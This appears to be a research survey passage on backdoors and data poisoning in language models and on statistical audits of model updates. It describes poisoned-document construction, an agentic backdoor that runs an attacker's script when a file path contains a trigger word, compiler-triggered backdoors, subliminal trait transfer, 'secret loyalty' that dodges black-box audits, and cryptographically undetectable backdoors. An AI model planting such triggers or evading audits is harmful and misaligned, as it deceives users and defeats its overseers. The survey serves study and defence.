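In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoored models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest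 model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Gibberish is a fairly harmless payload, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer. They used poisoned documents to train the models to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". All the later training, which turned the models into agents, used clean data.

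The backdoor survived it. Poison made up 0.1% of the initial training data, and the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned models never ran the script, and their general test scores were within a point of those of clean models. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model with 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

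A poisoned document corresponds to a malicious commit, but nobody can review training data the way programmers review a code change. The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 260 billion tokens. One person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 1,600 years to finish it. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment also looked ordinary. One, a programmer's note about a routine repair, mentioned in passing that a certain path should trigger the download.

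Reviewers can't rely on reading the weights to find a backdoor, because no single weight contains a rule about a file path. Theorems about undetectable backdoors also show limits on what any efficient inspection can guarantee.

### Compilers that change a model's answers

Before deploying a model, developers often run it through a deep-learning compiler, which rearranges its calculations to suit a particular processor. For example, the compiler may replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but a computer may round them differently.

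Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that an attacker can exploit the tiny rounding differences from compilation without modifying the compiler. The attacker prepares a model in which a trigger amplifies the rounding difference at one layer enough to change the answer. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the model's answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. The researchers tested six models with three widely used compilers on two kinds of hardware.

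This attack is almost the reverse of Thompson's, since the backdoor comes from the model rather than the compiler. It also doesn't copy itself into later models. But compiling the same model again with the same compiler would produce the same backdoored file, and a second compiler might not help, because the attack carried over from one compiler to another. Testers should at least examine the compiled model that users will run.

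Chen and colleagues also found inputs on which compilation changed the answers of 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They searched for inputs where a model's top two answers were nearly tied, so that a rounding difference could switch their order. These triggers are bugs rather than conditional backdoors because nobody planted them.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

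Developers often train one model on text written by another. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model can pass on a trait this way even if the text has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
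2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

This resembles Thompson's compiler, which passes a backdoor to its successor even though the successor's source doesn't contain it. A reviewer who read every list would find only numbers. But the trait is passed on much less reliably than Thompson's backdoor. Nief and colleagues saw the trait in the student only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. The trait disappeared when they trained all the weights.

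The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When the test used the same system prompt as the training, one student model named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, the figure was about 13%. So the prompt acted rather like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

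Researchers disagree about whether the two models must be related. Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that they had to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the models need not share starting weights, training data, size or design. The results may differ because that study used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots.

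Diverse double-compiling has no direct equivalent here, because no specification defines which numbers a teacher model should write next, and two teacher models without backdoors will write different lists.

Inspecting the student model may be more promising. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. This is a partial exception to the rule that nobody can read weights, though a favourite animal is much simpler to find than a payload with a secret trigger.

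### Signatures and training records

A signature on a file of weights does the same job as one on a release archive. It also lets developers who fine-tune the model state exactly which weights they started from. A provenance record adds the data, code and settings. As with software, someone still has to check the record against the run, and an accurate record of training on poisoned data would pass every check.

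Such records are more useful once somebody has discovered the poison. Liu and Sharma's signed record lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data, so a developer could identify models trained on a known set of malicious documents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system for developers who want to keep their data secret. The developer first commits to the data and weights, and an auditor can later request calculations on them with a proof that the answers are correct. An auditor could use this to count the documents that contain a suspicious string. But with a trigger like Hu and colleagues' file paths, the count would include many harmless documents that mention Anthropic.

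## Certifying that a model update changed only what was declared

A training record shows what went into an updated model but not which decisions the update changed. A developer who retrains a model to improve its medical answers usually wants its answers about law and history to stay the same. The obvious test is to compare the two versions, but as with ordinary programs, this is complicated because the update is supposed to change something.

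Usama and Qadir deal with this by having the developer declare, before training, the scope in which changes are allowed, such as "medical questions". After training, an auditor gives the same inputs to the model now in service (the incumbent) and the model that may replace it (the candidate). Every decision that differs outside the declared scope counts as leakage. If the auditor can show that leakage is below a tolerance such as 5%, the candidate gets a certificate.

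Conditional equivalence, the proof method for small C programs, also excludes some inputs from the comparison. Its proof covers every remaining input, whereas this certificate only bounds how often the two models differ.

### A scope that nobody can redraw

A developer who chose the scope after training could include every decision that had changed, and leakage would be zero. The developer therefore publishes a hash of the scope's definition before training, so that anyone can later check that the definition has not changed. The definition can be a rule, such as a list of subjects, or a written description that a fixed language model applies to each input.

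Three numbers describe the result:

- Scope mass is the share of all inputs that fall inside the declared scope.
- Leakage is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the two models decide differently.
- Containment is the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the scope.

Leakage means little without scope mass, since a developer who declares all inputs in scope can't leak.

In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to file science and technology news under business, as a company might want for its own archive. The declared scope was news classification, which made up 8.9% of the test inputs. The update changed 23.7% of decisions inside the scope and 21.8% outside it. For every 10,000 inputs, that is about 211 changes among the 890 in scope and 1,986 among the other 9,110. Containment, the share of changes that fell inside the scope, was therefore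 just under 10%.

### Why a limit on total change fails

It would be simpler to limit how often the two models disagree on all inputs. But total disagreement has two parts:

total = scope mass × change rate in scope + (1 − scope mass) × leakage

For the news update, the first part is 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1%. A limit of 2% on total change would reject this update even if it leaked nothing. A limit of 5% would allow the intended change, but it would also pass an update that changed nothing in scope and 5.5% of everything else. In the medical update of the same model, the intended changes alone come to 4.1%. No single limit on total change suits both updates, whereas a limit on leakage doesn't depend on how much the developer meant to change.

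### How many inputs the auditor needs

An auditor can measure leakage on ordinary traffic, because this only requires comparing the two models, without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that leakage is at most 2%, decides beforehand to test exactly 149 inputs outside the scope, and finds that the models agree on all of them. If leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no change would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, just under 5%, so the auditor could issue the certificate.

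Auditors watch the results come in and stop when the evidence looks good enough, which gives a bad update many chances to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2%. When they recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five inputs, they wrongly certified 33% of the updates.

Their main test remains valid whenever the auditor stops. It takes the probability of the observed results, averaged over every leakage rate from 0 to 100%, and divides it by their probability at a leakage of exactly 2%. If leakage really is 2%, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs. With no changes after t inputs, the average is 1/(t + 1), so the auditor can certify the update once

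1 / ((t + 1) × 0.98ᵗ) ≥ 20

This first happens at t = 451. The test needs this many inputs partly because it gives a valid bound for every tolerance at once. If the developer fixes the tolerance at 2% in advance, a one-sided test needs only 172 inputs, close to the theoretical minimum of 149.

Real updates leak a little, so certifying them takes more inputs. In simulations with a true leakage of 1%, half the tolerance, the main test typically needed 2,340 inputs and the one-sided test 1,070.

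Developers should include the tolerance in the published hash. Usama and Qadir did not, so they had to run the one-sided test at a stricter error level. They also divided the permitted error among the four candidates they considered for each update, because the best of several candidates may have passed by luck.

### What ordinary updates change

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law and news. They counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's decision. They trained 256 variants of six models from 2024 or earlier, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their methods included LoRA add-ons, training all the weights and reinforcement learning.

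Most updates changed many decisions outside their declared scope. With ordinary LoRA training, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and news updates were inside the declared scope. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers changed 6–14% of all decisions. One, an adaptation to Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

Accuracy scores showed little of this. The Qwen medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. The switches in each direction nearly cancelled out, so accuracy outside medicine rose by only 1.1 points.

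The news update leaked more than the medical or legal update, partly because its training data always listed "Business" as option C and "Science/Technology" as option D. The model had therefore partly learned to prefer one letter to another. More than 80% of its changes outside the scope were to C, and none were to D. When the researchers shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% in the Qwen model and from 30.5% to 11.4% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nobody had planted this pattern in the options, and a reviewer reading the training articles one by one could easily have missed it.

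Usama and Qadir also had a language model judge how well each input fitted the update's declared scope, but these judgements predicted changes outside that scope only about as well as chance. For the medical and legal updates, the gap in probability between the incumbent model's top two options was a much better predictor.

A simple inequality explains why close decisions change most easily. Let g be the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its top two options. The decision can change only if

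KL ≥ g²/2

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the candidate's probabilities have moved from the incumbent's. If the incumbent gave its first choice 60% and its second 30%, the divergence must be at least 0.045. Across the 256 variants, average divergence outside the scope tracked leakage very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Training the candidate to match the incumbent

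That correlation suggests keeping the divergence small during training. Usama and Qadir add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL on unlabelled prompts

The prompts don't need correct answers because the candidate only has to match the incumbent's probabilities. The researchers call this anchoring, and β sets its strength. The technique is older, and other researchers have used it to make new models agree more often with old ones. The table compares ordinary LoRA training with anchoring at β = 1. The intended effect is given in percentage points. For medicine and law, it is the gain in accuracy, and for news, it is the rise in the share of science articles filed under business.

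| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Effect, ordinary | Effect, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 7B, news | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Llama 8B, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama 8B, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama 8B, news | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

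None of the ordinary LoRA updates could be certified, even at 5%. With anchoring, all six combinations of model and update passed at 5% after 200 to 1,750 inputs. Llama's medical update needed β = 10, which reduced its leakage to 2.5%. All six passed again when the researchers retrained them with new random numbers and audited them on queries set aside until the end.

For the news update, simpler remedies either left too much leakage to certify or lost much of the intended change. Also training on 1,000 queries labelled with the incumbent's answers cut the Qwen model's leakage from 21.8% to 6.6% without weakening the update, but that was still above 5%. Applying only a quarter of the update's weight changes left leakage at 4.4–7.5% and cut the intended effect from 83 points to between 36 and 45.

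Anchoring had drawbacks too. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, ordinary training raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored training raised it by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also prevents useful side effects, because even a correction counts as leakage if it falls outside the declared scope. Training all the weights of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model took less than three minutes without anchoring, but 21 to 23 minutes with the version that passed. That version also needed a very low learning rate, which means the weights change very little at each step.

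The method worked on the largest model (72 billion parameters), where anchored updates leaked 1.5–2.8% and passed at 5%. It largely failed on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where no version passed reliably and anchored updates still leaked about 10% at the default learning rate.

An update that has no effect can still pass an audit for undeclared changes. Usama and Qadir could not confirm any improvement in medicine for three of the anchored medical updates that passed the final audit. A developer therefore has to test the intended change separately, against correct answers.

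### Several updates in a row

Small amounts of leakage can add up as each candidate becomes the next incumbent. Suppose the first and last models in a series disagree on an input that was outside every declared scope. At least one update must have changed that decision, and the change was leakage. The total drift outside all the scopes therefore can't exceed the sum of the separate leakages:

drift after T updates ≤ leakage₁ + leakage₂ + … + leakage_T

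To keep the chance of ever issuing a false certificate below 5%, the auditor allows a smaller chance of error for each new update, about 3% for the first and 0.8% for the second. The traffic used to audit an update must also be independent of the models the audit compares. If a developer uses an audit set to choose which model to promote, and then audits the next update on the same set, the simple guarantee no longer holds.

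Usama and Qadir applied medical, legal, news and fact-editing updates one after another. With ordinary training, the final Qwen model disagreed with the original on 19.0% of inputs outside all four scopes, and the Llama model on 41.1%. Anchoring reduced these figures to 4.3% and 5.8%. The certified bounds for the anchored models, calculated by adding the bounds for each update, were much looser, at 12.0% and 17.6%, because some updates changed the same decisions or reversed earlier changes.

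At 5% per update, the sum reaches 100% after about 20 updates and becomes useless. Each update also adds its scope to the exempt inputs, so the sum covers fewer inputs over time. After these four updates, about 41% of the traffic was exempt.

### Outputs that vary without an update

An unchanged model sometimes gives different answers to the same input because of rounding. Usama and Qadir measure this floor on disagreement by running the incumbent again with a different batch size. For answer letters, the floor was between 0.4% and 1.2% across the six models, and no certificate can go below it unless the server removes the variation. The following ranges are for the medical and news updates of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, with β at 1 or 10 for the anchored versions.

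| Output | Changed by different batching alone | Changed by ordinary updates | Changed by anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | 0.7–0.9% | 10–31% | 1.6–5.2% |
| Multiple-choice answer written out | 0.2–0.5% | 10–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Final answer to a maths problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8–16% | 4–13% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 10–26% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat response | 11–21% | 42–51% | 23–32% |

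The method fails completely for open-ended chat, where even the unchanged model could not pass at a tolerance of 10%. Batch-invariant software could reduce the change measured when the model stays the same, but Usama and Qadir did not test it. They also used another language model to judge whether a response's substance had changed, and did not check its judgements against people's.

A certificate for one type of output doesn't carry over to another. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's arithmetic. The update changed only 3.4% of the model's multiple-choice answers, which passed certification at the 5% threshold, but it changed 36.3% of its short factual answers. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts reduced the change in short factual answers only to 29.4%, while adding free-form prompts reduced it to 12.3%. The anchored models had trained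 on prompts in the same format as the audit, so their results are probably better than they would be on varied real traffic.

### An average that hid a rewritten group

Leakage is an average, so it may rise only slightly when almost all decisions on a small group of inputs change. Usama and Qadir trained the Qwen model on 400 deliberately false facts, with a declared scope of questions about the people and things in those facts. With ordinary training, the model learned to avoid the answer it would otherwise have chosen, and 98% of its decisions outside that scope changed. Anchoring reduced leakage to 5.3%.

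Most of the remaining changes were in questions that had the same form and answer options as the edited facts but were about other people and things. The anchored update changed 89.4% of the decisions on these questions. They made up 3.6% of the audit traffic, so they added about 3.3 points to average leakage. Leakage on the other out-of-scope inputs was 2.1%.

This update narrowly failed at 5%. If the group had been half as large, leakage would have been below 4% and a large enough audit would have certified the update. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring important groups separately and giving each its own test. An auditor who had done that here would have found the problem after a handful of questions. This only works for groups that someone thought to list, and a secret trigger would not be on the list.

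### Tests for harm

A developer may care more about whether the model got worse than about where its decisions changed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, a test for this that uses how often the old and new models disagree overall. Where the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the new model's error rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on less than 1% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by a full percentage point, and the developer can establish this without knowing any correct answers.

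If the models disagree more often, people supply correct answers for only a sample of the disagreements. For a disagreement rate ρ and tolerance ε, the number of answers needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² if people check inputs at random. When ρ is 10%, they need about a tenth as many answers. Balachandran also proves that no method can do much better.

DISCERN certified 56% of harmless updates without using any correct answers. For harmless updates with more disagreement, it typically needed 327 correct answers, while random checking needed 2,906. It caught 98.6% of updates that cut accuracy by at least two points. But it would have passed the Qwen medical update, which made the model slightly more accurate overall while changing a tenth of its decisions about other subjects. DISCERN and the leakage test therefore complement each other.

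An overall average can also hide harm to one group of users. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test each predefined group, or "slice", separately and keep the incumbent if the evidence is insufficient. They distinguish two release rules that are easy to confuse. Let D be the measured change in a slice's score, ε the tolerated loss and r the margin of error:

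no detected harm: D + r ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − r ≥ −ε

The first rule releases a model unless the data prove harm, so a model passes more easily when the data are poor. The second, a non-inferiority test, releases a model only if the data rule out a loss greater than ε. Suppose the true loss is 20 points, measured with a standard error of 10, and ε is 5. The first rule releases the model 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1%.

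In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, one slice had lost slightly more than the tolerance. A rule that blocked release only if harm was detected released the model in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The first rule misses more harm as the number of slices grows, because testers who run many checks usually require stronger evidence of harm from each. Repeated attempts also weaken a test. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 harmful candidates against an uncorrected test, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

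The safer rule may reject good updates. In a trial on handwritten digits, extra training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the test rejected every candidate. The test set had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. With so few, the paper's general formula for the margin of error would have required a candidate to outperform the incumbent by nearly 38 percentage points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already about 95% accurate.

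Many practical tools offer no such guarantee, but they can find problems that accuracy scores miss. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compares two versions of a text classifier on inputs with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces. On one dataset, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the examples that both versions classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

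### Checking which model is in service

A certificate applies only to the candidate model that the auditor tested. Someone who has the weights can check that their hash matches the certified one. Most users can't, because they reach the model through an API, an online service that returns only the model's answers. The operator may have replaced the model or compressed its weights to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether a service's answers and a reference model's could have come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an alteration 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 commercial Llama services tested gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

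Every useful update would fail this test, so it can't show that an update stayed within its scope. It is better suited to checking after release that the operator is still running the certified model, though it can miss changes there too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the same test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%. The paper also found that different serving software could make two copies of the same model look different.

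*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the service and several from the reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

### Rules on changes declared in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical devices that use AI declare changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker then needs no new application for each change in it, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

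According to the December 2024 version of the guidance, which Innolitics reproduces, a plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes, an explanation of how the maker will develop and validate them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Under a related draft for all medical devices, a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify, the law firm King & Spalding reports. That would rule out a declared scope that covers everything. Another law firm, Knobbe Martens, notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. A leakage test would fit well in the second part of a plan, but it could not replace evidence that the device is safe and effective.

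The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a new conformity assessment, the formal check that they meet the law, after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a new version that a developer trains separately and then installs.

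Usama and Qadir write that both sets of rules assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where its developer had declared it would. This is a fair reading of the rules' purpose, but Article 43(4) requires less. The provider must determine and document the changes beforehand, but the article doesn't specify a test to run afterwards or limit how broad the declaration can be. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects who must pay for later ones.

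The details may become clearer before the rules apply. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to Schnurr. In July, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start of the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, citing delays in preparing technical standards.

Schnurr also describes a problem that testing one model alone would miss. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, a second that uses this estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third that uses it to decide when to alert nurses after the operation. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alert system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.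 Every change in the first system is within its declared scope, so its leakage is zero. To find the problem, the hospital would have to run all three systems together, once with the old risk model and once with the new one, and compare the doses and alerts.

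## Hidden triggers that sampled tests miss

A leakage audit can find a hidden trigger only if one of the sampled inputs contains it. Suppose the trigger appears in a share p of the model's traffic. The chance that n independent inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n ≈ 3/p

An auditor needs to test about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that appears once in a hundred inputs. If the trigger appears once in a million inputs, the auditor needs to test three million.

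The attacker decides how rare the trigger is. If it contains a secret 128-bit key, random sampling would need about 10³⁹ inputs, which would take 3 × 10²² years at a billion inputs a second. A fuzzer can work out a plain password byte by byte, but it cannot do this with a cryptographic check like the one in xz. Skilled questioning of a model can fail too. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to show a behaviour only under narrow conditions, and black-box audits missed it.

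### What a 5% certificate allows

An update can contain such a trigger and still be certified at 5% leakage. If the trigger changes the model's answer on one input in a million, it adds 0.0001 percentage points to leakage, or 1/50,000 of the limit. An audit of 2,000 inputs, more than any of Usama and Qadir's six main anchored updates needed to pass at 5%, would have a 1 in 500 chance of including the trigger.

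The statistics are sound, but they describe ordinary traffic, and an attacker sends the trigger on purpose. Usama and Qadir do give a rule for traffic that changes after the audit:

leaked share of new traffic ≤ w × leaked share of audited traffic

Here w is the largest factor by which any input outside the declared scope is more common in the new traffic. If legal questions become twice as common and nothing else grows faster, w is 2, and a bound of 5% becomes 10%. But if an attacker raises the trigger's frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand, w is 1,000 and the bound is 5,000%, which is useless. If ordinary traffic never contains the trigger, no value of w is large enough. Usama and Qadir warn that a certificate gives no guarantee about "unsampled traffic".

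### A backdoor locked with a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for one kind of backdoor, no feasible choice of test inputs helps a tester find it. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to sell rejected applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

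The company can do this by adding a digital signature check to the model. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives its original answer. Anyone with the secret signing key can write a valid signature into the unimportant details of any application, but the model contains only the public key.

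Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honest one by sending inputs and reading the answers. "Efficient" has a technical meaning here: the running time may grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every key. The argument needs three premises:

1. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures of other messages.
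2. The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
3. The tester is efficient and does not have the secret key.

Any input on which the two models differ must therefore contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the first premise rules out. The proof covers any testing strategy, including random sampling and fuzzing. It also covers direct comparison of the two models, because it allows the tester to query both. In a real update, the models would also differ in intended ways, but those differences would not lead the tester to the trigger.

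Nobody has proved the first premise, but it holds if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Software signatures depend on the same kind of assumption. The attacker can build the model so that the second premise is true. In practice, the input also needs enough unimportant detail to hold a signature, which a photograph has but a short form may not.

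Even an applicant who has bought many altered applications cannot work out how to alter a new one to trigger the backdoor, so the company can keep charging.

Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check, but they still could not construct a triggering input, because the secret key isn't in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check. They showed that a network of about four layers can perform it for some signature schemes, so it would take up little space in a large model.

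### When the tester can read the weights

White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, because the tester receives the complete model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer. One uses a method called random Fourier features and computes its answer to an input x as

answer(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest developer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

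The attacker follows the same procedure with the same data but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding a certain small vector to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the model's answer. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

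The training records and proofs described earlier don't rule out this backdoor, because a trainer could prove that the right program ran on the right data and still plant the backdoor through the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply those numbers, or that several parties generate them together. They add that this helps a customer who only rents computing power. It is much less useful to a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise, because the trainer also chooses the method.

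The attack uses the same vector for every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that an outsider can efficiently find stronger manipulations of such a network than the backdoor provides, which would mean the secret gives its owner no real advantage.

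*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method by adding obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Applied to a neural network, this can conceal whether the network contains a signature check.

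The theorem holds only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. Otherwise, an obfuscated model would look suspicious because nobody could read it. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. But they describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

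Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must compress the input using random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

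Their backdoor, unlike the one in the loan example, relies on a vector known to the attacker. Adding this vector to any input changes the input a great deal but has almost no effect on the output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, they altered an image of an ankle boot by adding such a vector. The network placed the altered and original images much closer together than it placed two ordinary boots.

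Honest networks of this type also contain such vectors, but finding one is computationally infeasible. The attacker already knows one, and this leaves almost no mark on the weights. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the best possible test for telling a backdoored network from an honest one beats guessing by a margin roughly proportional to √(m/n).

| Result | Networks covered | What the tester may have | Main limit |
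|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Answers to chosen inputs | The check may be visible in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | One hidden layer of random features | Weights and training data | One altered input can reveal the key |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if honest developers obfuscate theirs too | Weights | No practical form of the obfuscation |
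| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing | Hides differences between inputs instead of forcing a chosen answer |

None of the three white-box results covers a language model whose developer trains every layer and publishes ordinary weights. The results also don't show that backdoors planted through poisoned data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think such backdoors are probably detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up traces of poisoning.

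*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can resist a backdoor in a model when the trigger is chosen at random. With unlimited computing power, defence is as hard as learning the task. With realistic limits, it can be easier than learning, but it becomes impossible once the models are complex enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks can in principle represent such programs, so a defence that works for all of them is unlikely, though one could still work on the models that developers actually train.

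### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. Nearby inputs then get nearly the same answer, so a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise has no effect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed this defence in 2022 and warned that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the answers for every input close to a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this barely affects the model's measured accuracy, because those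 inputs are a tiny share of the total.

Their own approach queries the model only at random inputs, and they introduce it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap round at n. Suppose the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and one of them is 37 + 45 modulo 100. The user picks a random number, say 80, and makes three other requests:

1. 37 + 80 gives 17.
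2. 45 − 80 gives 65.
3. 17 + 65 gives 82, the correct answer to 37 + 45.

Each attempt makes three requests, each with a 15% risk of error, so at most 45% of attempts should go wrong. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers, never sending the program the corrupted question, and takes the most common answer. This answer becomes more reliable with every repetition.

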